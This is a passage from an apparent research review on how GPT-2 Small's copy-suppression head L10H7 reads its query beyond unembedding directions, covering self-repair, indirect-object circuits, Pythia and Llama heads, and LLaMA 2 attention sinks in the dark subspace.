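A separate problem is that training a direction to have a larger effect will tend to select a part of the vector whose effect the rest counteracts. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a vector add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching all of it, so one part's effect can exceed the whole's only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Even the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful reached 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole residual vector. A direction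 they calculated from attention scores, without training it on the outcome of the patch, reached 111.5%. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, targeting the network's own effect instead of the largest possible one.

This second problem doesn't affect the 25% result, because McDougall and colleagues fixed the unembedding vectors in advance instead of searching for directions with a large effect. It is more relevant to the 61% result, where they fitted parameters. The objection about how rarely the answer changes doesn't apply here either, because deleting a component isn't meant to produce any particular answer.

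Makelov and colleagues point out that the mixing of disconnected and readable parts also affects deletion. In their toy network, deleting the component along the same diagonal turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes 0. One would conclude that the deleted direction carried the entire signal, although the network was using only the third value.

The residual stream does little to prevent this for L10H7. Information can't bypass the stream, but a single head reads at most 64 of its 768 dimensions, while the dot product q · u that determines the parallel component uses all 768.

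A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Let the unembedding vector be (1, 1) and the query input be (3, −1), and suppose the head reads only the first coordinate and gives T a score equal to it. The full score is 3. The component parallel to the unembedding vector is (1, 1), which scores 1, and the orthogonal component is (2, −2), which scores 2. Two thirds of the score seems to come from something other than the unembedding vector, even though the head reads only the first coordinate, which is part of that vector. The query input's second coordinate lowers the parallel score by 0.5 and raises the orthogonal score by 0.5, and the two effects cancel in the full score.

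Some of what L10H7 appears to read in the orthogonal component could be an artefact of this kind. A remedy suggested by Makelov and colleagues' check on their residual stream direction is to project the query onto only the part of W_U[T] that W_Q can read. In the example, this gives (3, 0) and recovers the full score. If L10H7 still lost most of its effect under that projection, that would be much stronger evidence than the 25% that it reads something besides the unembedding vector.

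### Unembedding directions that don't hold predictions

Even the part of the query that the projection keeps may not consist of predictions. In a small four-layer transformer, head 2 of layer 0 writes a vector that stays in the residual stream through layer 1, and six heads in layer 2 then write almost the opposite vector. Across 300 texts, the six heads together typically remove about 90% of the original vector. Most of this erasure stops when the vector is removed from their value inputs, so the heads are responding to the vector itself.

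Applying the logit lens to this vector before the erasure can make it look like a prediction. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the early head's output appears to favour " bottom" over " top". But its apparent contribution is the same when the head is given unrelated text, so that contribution can't depend on the sentence. The output has a component along the right unembedding directions, but later heads remove most of the output before it can affect the logits.

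L10H7 sits much closer to the end of its network, where fewer layers remain to erase anything, so its query input should contain more real predictions than the middle of a four-layer model. But a component along W_U[T] in layer 10 could still be temporary information that a later layer removes. It could also be a trace of T as an input token, because GPT-2 shares its embedding and unembedding matrices. The 25% that survives the simplest projection is therefore the share recovered from certain directions, and it may not all come from the model's predictions.

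## Where does the orthogonal component come from?

Because the residual stream is a running sum, we can try to trace the part of L10H7's query input that lies outside the unembedding direction to the earlier components that wrote it. On ordinary web text, those components may change from one sentence to the next. McDougall and colleagues looked for them in a narrow task instead, because other researchers had already identified most of the heads involved in it.

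### The indirect-object task

In this task, the model completes sentences such as "After John and Mary reached the shop, Mary handed some milk to". The right answer is the indirect object, " John". The subject, " Mary", appears twice. The usual measure of performance is the logit difference, which is the logit of " John" minus the logit of " Mary".

In GPT-2 Small, three name mover heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) attend from the last word to " John" and copy it into the prediction. Two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to " John" but lower its logit, though not enough to change the model's answer. Layers 10 and 11 also contain backup heads, which normally contribute fairly little but copy " John" more strongly when a researcher removes the name movers.

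Indirect object identification doesn't require all the heads GPT-2 Small uses for it. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, a one-layer model with two heads solves a symbolic version of the task perfectly after training only on that version. GPT-2 Small presumably has negative and backup heads because they are useful on other text.

### Self-repair

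*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three name movers reduced the model's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Later components change their outputs and make up for most of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In the same experiment, the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding these heads at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so they cause part of the repair.

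Negative heads contribute to the repair by doing less. Once the name movers stop predicting " John", L10H7 has little to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated each component's share of the repair as

(y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

where x_c is the component's contribution to the logit difference in the intact model, y_c is its contribution after the removal, and the sum covers all components downstream of the name movers. Suppose a negative head normally lowers the logit difference by 2 and lowers it by only 0.5 after the removal. It then adds 1.5 to the repair without ever favouring " John". L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the total. This total is a net figure, so any component that changes in the wrong direction makes it smaller and the other shares larger.

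Self-repair also occurs outside this task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token, which resembles copy suppression. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained them.

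In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads while running models on ordinary training text, and found self-repair in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it more than made up for the removed head's effect. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

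Some of the repair that follows a head's removal doesn't depend on later heads reading any signal. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so LayerNorm amplifies what the remaining components wrote. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair of direct effects to this rescaling. However, rescaling does not explain the backup heads in the indirect-object task. Gong and colleagues measured how much more each head mattered after the name movers were removed, and the backup heads kept about 80% of that increase when the LayerNorm divisors were held fixed. These heads must be reading something that changes when the name movers are removed.

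### Tracing L10H7's attention to the name movers

To find out what makes L10H7 prefer " John" to " Mary", McDougall and colleagues analysed the difference between its attention scores for the two names:

Δs = qᵀ W_QK (k_IO − k_S1)

Here q is the query input at the last word, k_IO is the key input at " John" (the indirect object), and k_S1 is the key input at the first " Mary" (the subject). The query and key inputs are sums of the outputs of earlier components, so Δs is a sum over pairs of one query-side component and one key-side component. The two largest pairs combine L9H9 or L9H6 on the query side with the first MLP layer on the key side. These two pairs fit the simple account, in which the name movers write the prediction of " John" and the first MLP layer identifies " John" at its position.

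They then split each pair further. Let a be a component's contribution to the query and b a component's contribution to the key difference. On the query side, a∥ lies along W_U[" John"] and a⊥ is the rest. On the key side, b∥ lies along the direction of the first MLP layer's output, which represents the token's identity, and b⊥ is the rest. Each pair then gives four terms:

a∥ᵀ W_QK b∥ + a∥ᵀ W_QK b⊥ + a⊥ᵀ W_QK b∥ + a⊥ᵀ W_QK b⊥

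For the name movers L9H6 and L9H9, the orthogonal query term was slightly larger than the parallel one. If L10H7 found " John" purely through its unembedding vector, the two terms with a⊥ would be close to zero. The ten largest terms in the ranking all have one of these two name movers on the query side, and eight of them use its orthogonal component.

So the heads that write the prediction of " John" also write the other signal that L10H7 reads. A common source would help explain why the two components tend to matter for the same completions on web text.

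The exact balance between the two terms is less informative. W_U[" John"] has parts that L10H7 cannot read, and these can shift attribution from the parallel term to the orthogonal one. The ranking also leaves out many small terms, whose sum could shift the balance in either direction.

### Changing the name movers' output

The decomposition shows what adds up to the score, but not how the heads behave when part of it changes. McDougall and colleagues tested this with three interventions.

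In one experiment, activations from sentences containing three different names replaced the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers. L10H7's attention to " John" then exceeded its attention to " Mary" by only 0.08 on average, and L11H10's by 0.0006. This is strong evidence that the name movers supply nearly everything these heads use to tell the two names apart. But the replacement changes the parallel and orthogonal components together, so it can't show how much each one matters.

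McDougall and colleagues projected the name movers' output either onto W_U[" John"] or away from it, and passed the result only to the queries of later heads, keeping the LayerNorm scale frozen. They concluded that the unembedding direction carries only part of the name movers' influence on the negative heads. Removing this direction made little difference to most backup heads.

They also edited L10H7's output in this experiment, because L11H10 responds to it. After L10H7 has suppressed " John", L11H10 has less of the prediction left to suppress. On web text, up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss passes through L11H10. An experiment that changes only the name movers can therefore misrepresent L11H10's own response to them.

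For the third intervention, McDougall and colleagues added a multiple of L9H9's output to a copy of the residual stream just before a head, then recomputed the head's query from that copy. They repeated this with only the part of the output along W_U[" John"], and again with only the part orthogonal to it. The negative heads' attention scores for " John" rose with the multiple in all three versions, so either component alone can increase their attention to " John". This held whether the addition came before or after LayerNorm and whether or not the scale was frozen.

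Backup heads should attend less to " John" as the signal grows, but they did not when the added vector was the parallel component.

The expectation came from the heads' weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated

MLP₀(W_E)ᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

using the OV matrix of a name mover and the QK matrix of a later head. Each entry is the attention that the later head would pay to one name after the name mover had copied another. For each of 141 names, they ranked all the names that the name mover might have copied by how much attention they would direct to it. A median rank of 1 means that the head usually attends to a name most when the name mover has copied that same name, and a median near 141 means that it then attends to the name least.

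| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of attending to " John" on its logit | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Attention to " John" when the name movers predict it | More | Less |
| Median rank of the copied name, out of 141 | 1 | 136 to 141 for L10H2, L10H10 and L11H2 |
| Response to the parallel component alone | More attention | The expected drop in attention is absent |

(The ranks in the table are for the two name movers in layer 9.)

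These results make it less likely that the orthogonal component is specific to L10H7, since a second group of heads depends on it more heavily. They do not show that both groups read the same direction, because the name movers' output can contain several signals and each later head reads its own 64-dimensional subspace.

The backup heads' signal may not always come directly from the copying heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, removing ten retrieval heads (heads that copy information from the context) one after another almost eliminates copy suppression and increases the backup response. Deleting the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads still weakens copy suppression, but the backup heads' contributions hardly change or fall slightly. In that model, backup heads seem to respond to some indirect effect of losing the retrieval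 heads, not just to the absence of their output.

### What the name movers might be writing

The orthogonal component may encode the position that the name movers copied from. A name mover that attends to " John" could copy the position of " John" along with the name, because the residual stream can hold both. L10H7 could then attend to that position without matching the name. McDougall and colleagues report no direct test of this, but their decomposition counts against it. The largest orthogonal terms pair the name movers' output with the part of the key that represents the token's identity, whereas a position signal should mostly match information about position.

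A later study provides better evidence, although it was about self-repair. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used 300 pairs of indirect-object sentences with the two names swapped, so that " John" is the right answer in one sentence and " Mary" in the other. They replaced the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 with a mixture of their outputs on the two sentences, varying the mixture from all original to all from the other sentence.

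L10H7's contribution to the logit difference changed almost linearly with the mixture. The fitted slope was −0.886 on a scale from +1 (the original output) to −1 (the output from the other sentence), or about 1.8 logits over the whole range. L10H7 reduced the logit difference less as the name movers' evidence for the right name weakened. No other head had a slope a sixth as large.

Swapping the names doesn't change the indirect object's position. If the name movers wrote only that position, their outputs would be roughly the same for both sentences, and mixing the outputs would have little effect. The large slope means that L10H7 gets information about the particular name. Ahmad and colleagues did not separate this information into parallel and orthogonal components, so a position signal could still make a smaller contribution.

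The name movers could also write a general signal that copying has happened, without indicating which name they copied. A suppression head could use this signal, and it seems an even more natural way to hold back a backup head. But the signal would be the same in both of Ahmad and colleagues' sentences, so it can't account for L10H7's response to the mixture. It also can't account for the orthogonal terms in Δs if the names and their order are balanced across sentences, because a signal that raises L10H7's scores for " John" and " Mary" equally cancels out of the difference.

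The weights of backup heads support the same conclusion. The copied name ranks near the bottom, which a constant signal can't explain because it would add the same amount to every entry within a ranking and leave the ranks unchanged. The name movers' output therefore contains name-specific information that can make backup heads attend less to the copied name. Since these heads don't depend much on the parallel component, at least some of this information is probably in the orthogonal one. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because ranks don't show how large an effect is.

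None of this rules out a general copying signal on ordinary text, where L10H7 also divides its attention between the predicted word and the marker at the start of the text. Such a signal could move attention from the marker to the words without favouring any one of them. Comparing the scores of two names can't detect this, but restricting the query to unembedding directions, as McDougall and colleagues did on OpenWebText, would remove the signal along with everything else outside those directions.

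The remaining candidate is content specific to the name. Along with W_U[" John"], the name movers may write unembedding vectors of related tokens, such as "John" without the leading space or other names. L10H7 often suppresses close variants of the token it attends to, so it could plausibly read them on the query side too. The decomposition would count these vectors as orthogonal, even though they are still part of the next-token prediction.

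The evidence for this is mixed. Projecting the query onto a token's whole family of variants helped on web text when combined with the fitted parameters. But in 57 of 6,000 completions, the result still differed from the original model by a KL divergence of at least 0.1, and in 39 of these the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues took this as a sign that the projection was missing cases of copy suppression, not that the head was doing another task. If the missing part consists of unembedding vectors, many of them must belong to tokens outside the family. For " John", these might be names with a different root, which their definition of related tokens excludes.

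The orthogonal component may also be a by-product of how name movers write. Each head can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, and W_U[" John"] need not lie entirely inside it. If that subspace were random, the head's output could reach a cosine similarity of at most about 0.29 with W_U[" John"]. Training should improve on this, but even at 0.5 the orthogonal part of the output would be 1.7 times as long as the parallel part. The orthogonal part could still differ systematically from name to name, and L10H7 could use it to identify the name just as well as the parallel part.

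On this explanation, a name mover writes one vector for " John", and L10H7 learns to detect that vector. Researchers split it into two components because they chose W_U[" John"] as their reference, so the orthogonal component wouldn't carry separate information. It would also be unsurprising for the orthogonal component to be slightly larger than the parallel one.

Ahmad and colleagues found some support for this in the weights. For ten later heads, they measured how closely each head's query weights align with the direction in which L9H6 and L9H9 write. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of the head's response to the mixture, while the corresponding correlations for key and value weights were weakly negative and not significant. How strongly a head responds therefore seems to depend on how well its queries match what the name movers write, which need not be an unembedding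 vector. Ten heads on one task is a small sample, and the weaker slopes are less secure than L10H7's, since two of the heads no longer passed the significance test when Ahmad and colleagues left the unmodified runs out of the fit.

The by-product explanation fits negative heads better than backup heads. A head that responded to the name mover's whole vector should respond to either its component along W_U[" John"] or its orthogonal component, as L10H7 does. Backup heads respond to the output but largely ignore the component along W_U[" John"], so they must be more selective. They may have learned to read only directions that the name movers write to and other components predicting " John" do not. This would let them distinguish the name movers' prediction from the same prediction by another component, but nobody has shown that they do this.

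## Does the orthogonal component matter more for some inputs and models than for others?

In the indirect-object sentences, the same name movers write both the component of L10H7's query input along W_U[" John"] and the component orthogonal to it. If ordinary text works the same way, the two components should tend to matter in the same cases. McDougall and colleagues found that they do on OpenWebText. However, the softmax and the choice of completions can each produce the same pattern, which weakens the evidence that ordinary text works this way.

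### The comparison across prompts

McDougall and colleagues first projected the query onto each source token's unembedding vector and measured the change in attention. They used the 5% of completions where L10H7 helped the model most and, in each, the two source tokens the head attended to most, excluding the start marker. They then repeated the test with only the orthogonal component and plotted the two changes in attention against each other.

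The changes were correlated. When removing the orthogonal component sharply reduced attention to a token, removing the parallel component usually did too. McDougall and colleagues infer that L10H7 is unlikely to attend to tokens for a reason unrelated to copy suppression. If it did, attention to some tokens would depend on the orthogonal component alone. Removing that component would make attention to those tokens collapse, while removing the parallel component would hardly change it, and few tokens showed this pattern.

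### How the softmax can produce the correlation

If a token has the score s, its share of the attention is

e^s / (e^s + e^m)

where m is the log-mass of the competing tokens, meaning the logarithm of the sum of e^score over all the other source positions. Suppose that s is 4, and that m stays fixed when we remove part of the query.

| Parallel + orthogonal contribution | Log-mass of competitors | Full attention | Parallel only | Orthogonal only |
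|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 + 2 | 8 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0 + 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The two components contribute the same amounts in the first two rows, but removing either one lowers the token's share of attention by 0.38 in the first row and by less than 0.02 in the second. Plotting the two changes against each other would suggest that the orthogonal component matters more where the parallel one does, although the rows differ only in the competition from other tokens. The same thing happens with less extreme log-masses of 4 and 6, where the token starts with 0.50 and 0.12 of the attention and loses 0.38 and 0.10, respectively.

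Attention to a token can't fall by more than its starting value, which limits both drops. If that starting value varies between texts, the drops can be correlated even when the two contributions to the score are unrelated.

But the softmax doesn't explain why so few tokens depended on the orthogonal component alone. A token like the one in the last row would stand out on the plot, with a large drop in one version and none in the other. The small number of such tokens is therefore better evidence for McDougall and colleagues' inference than the correlation is.

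### The choice of completions

That scarcity may be partly due to the sample, which contains only completions where L10H7 reduces the loss a lot. The head lowers the logit of almost any token it attends to, but this reduces the loss much more if the model was wrongly predicting that token. Lowering the logit of a wrong token by 1 reduces the loss by 0.38 if the token had a probability of 0.5, and by only 0.0006 if it had a probability of 0.001. If L10H7 sometimes attended to tokens that the model wasn't predicting, those completions could count against the inference, but they would rarely make it into the top 5%.

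Taking the two most-attended tokens in each completion introduces another bias, in the opposite direction. A token usually needs a high total score to be selected, so a selected token with a small parallel contribution will usually have a large orthogonal one. This would make the two contributions look less positively related than they are. We can't tell from attention changes in this sample which bias is larger.

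### Comparing raw scores

It would be better to compare the contributions before the softmax. Let k be the key-side vector of token T and k̄ the average key-side vector of the other source tokens in the text. The two quantities to compare are

Δ∥ = q∥ᵀ W_QK (k − k̄)

Δ⊥ = q⊥ᵀ W_QK (k − k̄)

Their sum is T's score minus the average score of its competitors. Subtracting the average removes anything that raises every score equally. Neither quantity depends on how much attention T started with.

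The sample should consist of random completions and include source tokens that get little attention. Comparing each token with itself across different texts would also help, because some tokens' keys may respond strongly to almost any query. That would make both contributions large for those tokens and small for others.

If Δ⊥ rose in proportion to Δ∥ for a given token T, that would support the idea that earlier heads write a single vector and that researchers impose the split into two components. If Δ⊥ stayed about the same however strongly the model predicted T, it would act more like a fixed preference for T. If Δ⊥ were large in texts where Δ∥ is close to zero and the logit lens gives neither T nor related tokens a high probability, that would be evidence of a separate reason to attend. McDougall and colleagues already did this kind of decomposition for the indirect-object task, so extending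 it to web text wouldn't require a new method.

### Where the improved projection fails

The failures of the query projections also suggest inputs where the orthogonal component may matter. In the simplest projection's worst failures, L10H7's original attention peaked on a capitalised word nine times as often as the recomputed attention did. In 39 of the improved projection's 57 failures (completions with a KL divergence of at least 0.1 from the original model), the head also attended most to a capitalised word.

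McDougall and colleagues interpret these failures as undetected copy suppression, which is plausible. In English, a capitalised word in the middle of a sentence is usually a name. Names tend to recur within a text, so models often predict them by copying, and a copy-suppression head should attend to them often. If L10H7 were doing some other task in these cases, it would not be obvious why so many of them involve names.

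They support this reading by noting that 39 out of 57 (68%) is far above the rate of capitalised words in ordinary language. The failures should instead be compared with successful cases where the head has an equally large effect, because L10H7 may attend to capitalised words in a large share of those too. Several of McDougall and colleagues' own examples of copy suppression involve names, such as " Adobe" and " Beijing". With just 57 failures, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 79%.

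The threshold will also count the same logit error as a failure more often for names than for other words if the model tends to predict repeated names more confidently. When the projection leaves the logit of a token with a probability of 0.5 about 0.9 too high, the KL divergence reaches the threshold of 0.1. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the logit has to be about 2.7 too high.

Even if names are harder for the projection, missing information in the query is only one possible reason. Most individual names are rare, so there may be too few examples to estimate their fitted scales and biases well. In that case, the failures would reflect the fitting more than what L10H7 reads.

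Alternatively, the head may read a general prediction that the next token is a name, without specifying which name. Earlier layers could write this prediction as a direction shared by the unembedding vectors of many names. This direction would draw attention to every name in the text, whereas the projection for " Beijing" keeps only the part that lies along the unembedding vectors of " Beijing" and closely related tokens. A researcher could test this by adding the average unembedding vector of common names to the span and checking whether the failures disappear.

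### Other GPT-2 models and Pythia

The orthogonal component might matter less in other models if L10H7 is unusual. The evidence from GPT-2 Medium covers only the parallel component. Two of that model's three most negative heads stood out in the test that uses unembedding vectors as the whole query, which suggests that they, like L10H7, can find tokens this way. The third didn't, so it may rely more on something else.

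A head in Stanford's retrained version of GPT-2 Small seems to depart further from the simple account. Like L10H7, it opposes the right name less when a researcher removes the name movers. But in the unmodified model it attends equally to the right name and to the second mention of the wrong one. A head that simply followed the name movers' prediction should attend more to the right name.

The Pythia models are a useful comparison because they have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so W_U[T] isn't also the embedding of T. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in these models too, but it was weaker. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked it through training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The suppression heads appeared at around the same point as the name movers, although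 their strength varied between models.

In Pythia, these heads help with the indirect-object task because, unlike L10H7, they lower the logit of the wrong name, which appears twice. Tigges and colleagues explain that the model already predicts both names strongly before these heads act, and the heads then suppress the one that occurs more often. If that's right, which name a head suppresses may depend on how often the name appears as well as how strongly the model predicts it.

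However, Tigges and colleagues identified these heads partly by requiring a score above 10% on the copy suppression-preserving ablation, and many heads in GPT-2 Small that don't do copy suppression score above 50%. They also required the heads to affect the task in the expected direction, which makes the classification more credible. Neither criterion shows what the heads read in the query.

Dahiya and Blondin report that in the 160-million-parameter model, the main suppression head gives an average of 0.934 of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name. Both mentions are the same token, so if the head matched a predicted name against token identity alone, it would give them equal attention, at most half each. The first mention instead gets at most 0.066 on average, which requires their attention scores to differ by at least 2.6.

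That difference could come from distance, since Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, or from information at the second mention showing that the name is a repeat. An effect of distance alone would require nothing extra in the query, but using the information about repetition would require a query component that matches it, and there is no obvious reason why the name's unembedding vector would. The two larger models that Dahiya and Blondin studied provide weaker evidence, because their heads give the second mention only 0.336 and 0.527 of their attention. The first figure is compatible with equal attention to both mentions, and the second is barely above one half.

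In their transplant experiment, the head improved the early model's answers while reading that model's own residual stream, so much of what it reads must be present before the model has learned to suppress anything. Splitting the transplanted head's query into parallel and orthogonal components would show whether both are present from the start or earlier layers develop one of them later in training.

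A head can suppress tokens without reading a prediction. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models trained to sort lists, in which one head copies tokens and another suppresses the same tokens. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output. Its attention weights are similar to the copying head's, and it seems to slightly correct that head's output. These are toy models trained on an artificial task, but they mean that suppression in a new model isn't by itself evidence that the head reads unembedding vectors.

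### Larger models

In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copying on web text, but each had a much smaller direct effect than the strongest heads in smaller models. Some suppressed predicted tokens on web text but not in repeated random sequences. On the indirect-object task, the heads no longer divided clearly into positive and negative ones. Larger models have many more heads and may spread the work across more of them.

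*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) offers similar evidence. It examines questions with several right answers, where a model has to avoid repeating answers it has already given. Attention lowers the logits of those earlier answers, but most heads contribute moderately both to promoting new answers and to suppressing old ones. It may be hard to find a head in such a model whose query is as easy to interpret as L10H7's.

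The researchers who discovered copy suppression said that the heads responsible for it in larger models don't seem to use only the unembedding directions, because no other head looked as clean as L10H7 when they projected the heads' outputs onto unembedding vectors. This is evidence about what the heads write, and it may not apply to what they read. The two differ widely in L10H7, where projecting the output preserves 81.1% of the head's effect but the simplest projection of the query preserves only 25%.

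More recent work on larger models hasn't settled the question. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studies five heads in Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that help the model abandon its original answer when a question is negated. Restoring these heads' outputs to their values without the negation undid 21.4% of the shift between the original and alternative answers, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads in the same layers. Restoring only the part of one head's output that comes from the original answer's tokens made that answer about 14% more likely.

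These heads respond to the negation, but their queries may not represent it directly. Earlier layers may already have changed the provisional prediction, and the heads could be responding to that change along unembedding directions. They could also be reading a separate signal that the question is negated. Restoring a head's output changes what it writes under either explanation, so distinguishing them would require restoring the query's parallel and orthogonal components separately.

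## Do directions that the unembedding barely reads steer attention in larger models?

Directions that the unembedding barely reads appear to steer attention in the LLaMA 2 models, although the mechanism differs from L10H7's. Cancedda studied the pretrained versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, partly to test whether a model keeps long-range information about a text in directions that barely affect its next prediction. The models turned out to use these directions mainly for the attention sink, a token that receives a head's attention when attending to other tokens would not be useful.

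### Sorting directions by their effect on the logits

The singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix gives a set of orthogonal directions in the residual stream. Cancedda ranked them by decreasing singular value and split them into 20 equal bands, the last of which is the dark subspace. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one singular value is far larger than the rest, and its direction mostly reflects how common each token is. The other singular values fall off only at the very end, so the 5% cutoff for the dark subspace is a convention.

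A spectral filter keeps a vector's components in some bands and deletes the rest. If the columns of V_k are the directions in the k strongest bands, V_k V_kᵀ x is the part of x that lies in those bands. Cancedda applied these filters to the output of one MLP layer or to the whole residual stream after a layer, and measured the average loss on 405 English web texts. If dark signals were noise, deleting only the last band would barely change the loss.

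In the 13-billion-parameter model, filtering MLP layers 0 and 3 (counted from zero) did far more damage than filtering any other MLP layer. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let the last 5% through, so the part of the layer's output that matters most for the loss is dark. A milder filter, which removes only what is dark for both the unembedding and embedding matrices, still did more damage at this layer than a filter based on random directions.

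In layer 0, by contrast, the loss began to recover once the filter kept about 40% of the unembedding's directions, but it stayed poor until the filter kept about 90% of the embedding's directions. This layer seems to move information from the directions that represent input tokens into those that affect predictions. Whether a direction counts as "dark" therefore depends on which matrix is used as the reference.

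### A constant vector at the first token

Every LLaMA 2 prompt begins with the same start marker, and no position can attend to later ones, so the marker's residual stream is identical in every text. Cancedda measured its length at each layer and found that MLP layer 3 adds a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the dark subspace. The vector stays there until the last few layers, which erase it and write a prediction of how texts begin. In the 7-billion-parameter model, MLP layer 1 writes the corresponding vector, and in the largest model, MLP layers 2 and 8 build it in two steps.

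LLaMA 2 rescales each residual vector before a head reads it, much as LayerNorm does. At the first position, the dark vector is much longer than the rest of the residual vector, so it still makes up most of the vector after rescaling. The key and value that each head computes for the start marker must therefore come largely from directions that barely affect the logit lens's output.

To check whether this one vector explains the damage from filtering, Cancedda filtered the residual stream at the first token only. The loss again fell sharply when the filter let the last band through.

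In another experiment, Cancedda swapped the filtered parts of the stream between two texts, at the same layer and position. This changes every position except the first, where both texts have the same vector. The sharp fall disappeared, so swapping the dark components alone did little harm. The model doesn't seem to need much of whatever text-specific information the other tokens have in the dark subspace to predict the next token.

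However, the swap preserves whatever the dark components at a given position share across texts. If every query contained the same dark vector, and that vector drew attention to the start marker, the swap would replace it with an identical copy. The experiment is therefore good evidence against an important context-dependent signal in the dark subspace, but it can't rule out a constant signal on the query side.

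Cancedda also built filters that always keep the dark band and delete the bands just above it. One of these filters, applied after layer 12, removed 1,280 of the 5,120 directions (25%), and the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. On average, the model gave the actual next token about three quarters of its original probability. Results were similar on computer code and for the other two model sizes. So the last 5% of directions matter more to the model than many directions with a larger effect on the logits.

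The generated text differed in the same way. Cancedda filtered the stream after layer 3 and asked the model about grizzly bears in Alaska. Deleting directions that are dark for both matrices produced strings such as "the E, the S, the E", while keeping the dark band and deleting a similar number of other directions produced a coherent paragraph about bears. Cancedda suggests that heads copy too much from earlier tokens when they have no sink. But deleting random directions after the same layer also led to repetition, so repetition alone doesn't show that a sink is missing.

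These filtering experiments measure the loss, which deleting the dark vector could raise in two ways. The start marker's key might stop attracting attention, so heads attend to irrelevant words instead. Or heads might still attend to the marker but copy more from it, because rescaling amplifies what remains once this long vector is removed. Recording the attention weights before and after the deletion would distinguish between these explanations.

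### Why attending to the marker does almost nothing

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so lowering all the scores can't reduce the head's total attention. Cancedda explains in an appendix how a head can instead attend to a sink and copy little from it. A head's output is the attention-weighted average of the vectors W_OV h_s, where h_s is the residual vector at source position s. For every head in the LLaMA 2 models, the start marker's vector, W_OV h_0, is much shorter than the vectors from other tokens. It is also darker, so what little the head copies has almost no effect on the logits.

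Suppose ordinary tokens each supply a vector of length 1 and the marker supplies one of length 0.02. A head that gives the marker 95% of its attention then adds a vector no longer than about 0.07. If it had to divide all its attention among ordinary tokens, it could add a vector of length up to 1, even in a text where its output would not be useful.

This covers what the head copies. For the sink to work, the head must also attend to the marker in the first place, which depends on the score

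qᵀ W_QK h_0

Since h_0 never changes, W_QK h_0 is a fixed vector for each head, apart from the rotation LLaMA 2 applies to encode distance. If most of a head's queries share a component in the direction of this vector, the marker gets a high score by default.

Context can then shift the head's attention away from the sink even though the marker's score stays constant. If the marker always scores 6 and fifty irrelevant tokens score 0, the marker gets 89% of the attention. If one of the fifty becomes relevant and its score rises to 9, that token gets 95% and the marker's share falls to about 5%.

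Cancedda's account doesn't identify the query directions that match the marker's key. Those directions need not be dark, because W_QK can pair any query-side direction with any key-side direction. The LLaMA 2 experiments support only the claim that heads read dark directions on the key side.

### Other tokens that look like the start marker

Some ordinary tokens also receive attention from nearly all the tokens that follow them. Among 404,748 token-layer pairs in the 13-billion-parameter model, Cancedda found 12,236 in which the token received high average attention with little variation. From about layer 13 onwards, the dark component of these tokens' residual vectors grew relative to the rest.

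The February 2024 preprint left open whether the heavily attended tokens were additional sinks. In it, Cancedda compared whole residual vectors and found that these tokens, like tokens in general, had a cosine similarity close to zero with the start marker. In the published version, Cancedda instead took the dot product of each token's key with the marker's key and averaged over heads. By this measure, the heavily attended tokens resembled the marker much more than other tokens did, and Cancedda concluded that they probably do act as sinks.

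The two comparisons are consistent. Each head in this model reduces the stream's 5,120 dimensions to a key of 128, so vectors at right angles in the stream can still produce similar keys, as with L10H7's queries.

But the keys are similar in part because of how Cancedda chose the tokens. A token that attracts attention from almost every later position must have a key that matches almost every query, as the start marker's key does. Comparing the value vectors as well would be more informative, because a true sink should also write very little. In the swap experiment, moving these tokens' dark components into other texts did little harm. Either the model can work with the start marker as its only sink, or the extra sinks depend less on their dark components than the growth of those components suggests.

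### How the sink differs from L10H7's signal

The sink shows that the strongest of the three claims about reading beyond the unembedding can hold in a real model. The dark vector hardly affects the logit of any token, so it isn't a prediction of a related word. No comparable test has shown this for L10H7's orthogonal component.

| | Attention sink in LLaMA 2 | Orthogonal component in L10H7 |
|---|---|---|
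| Where the signal is | In the key input, at the first token | In the query input, at the destination token |
| How it varies | Identical in every text | Changes with the context |
| Relation to the unembedding | Almost entirely in the weakest 5% of directions | Orthogonal to one token's unembedding vector |
| Effect on attention | Draws attention away from ordinary tokens | Helps select a particular earlier token |

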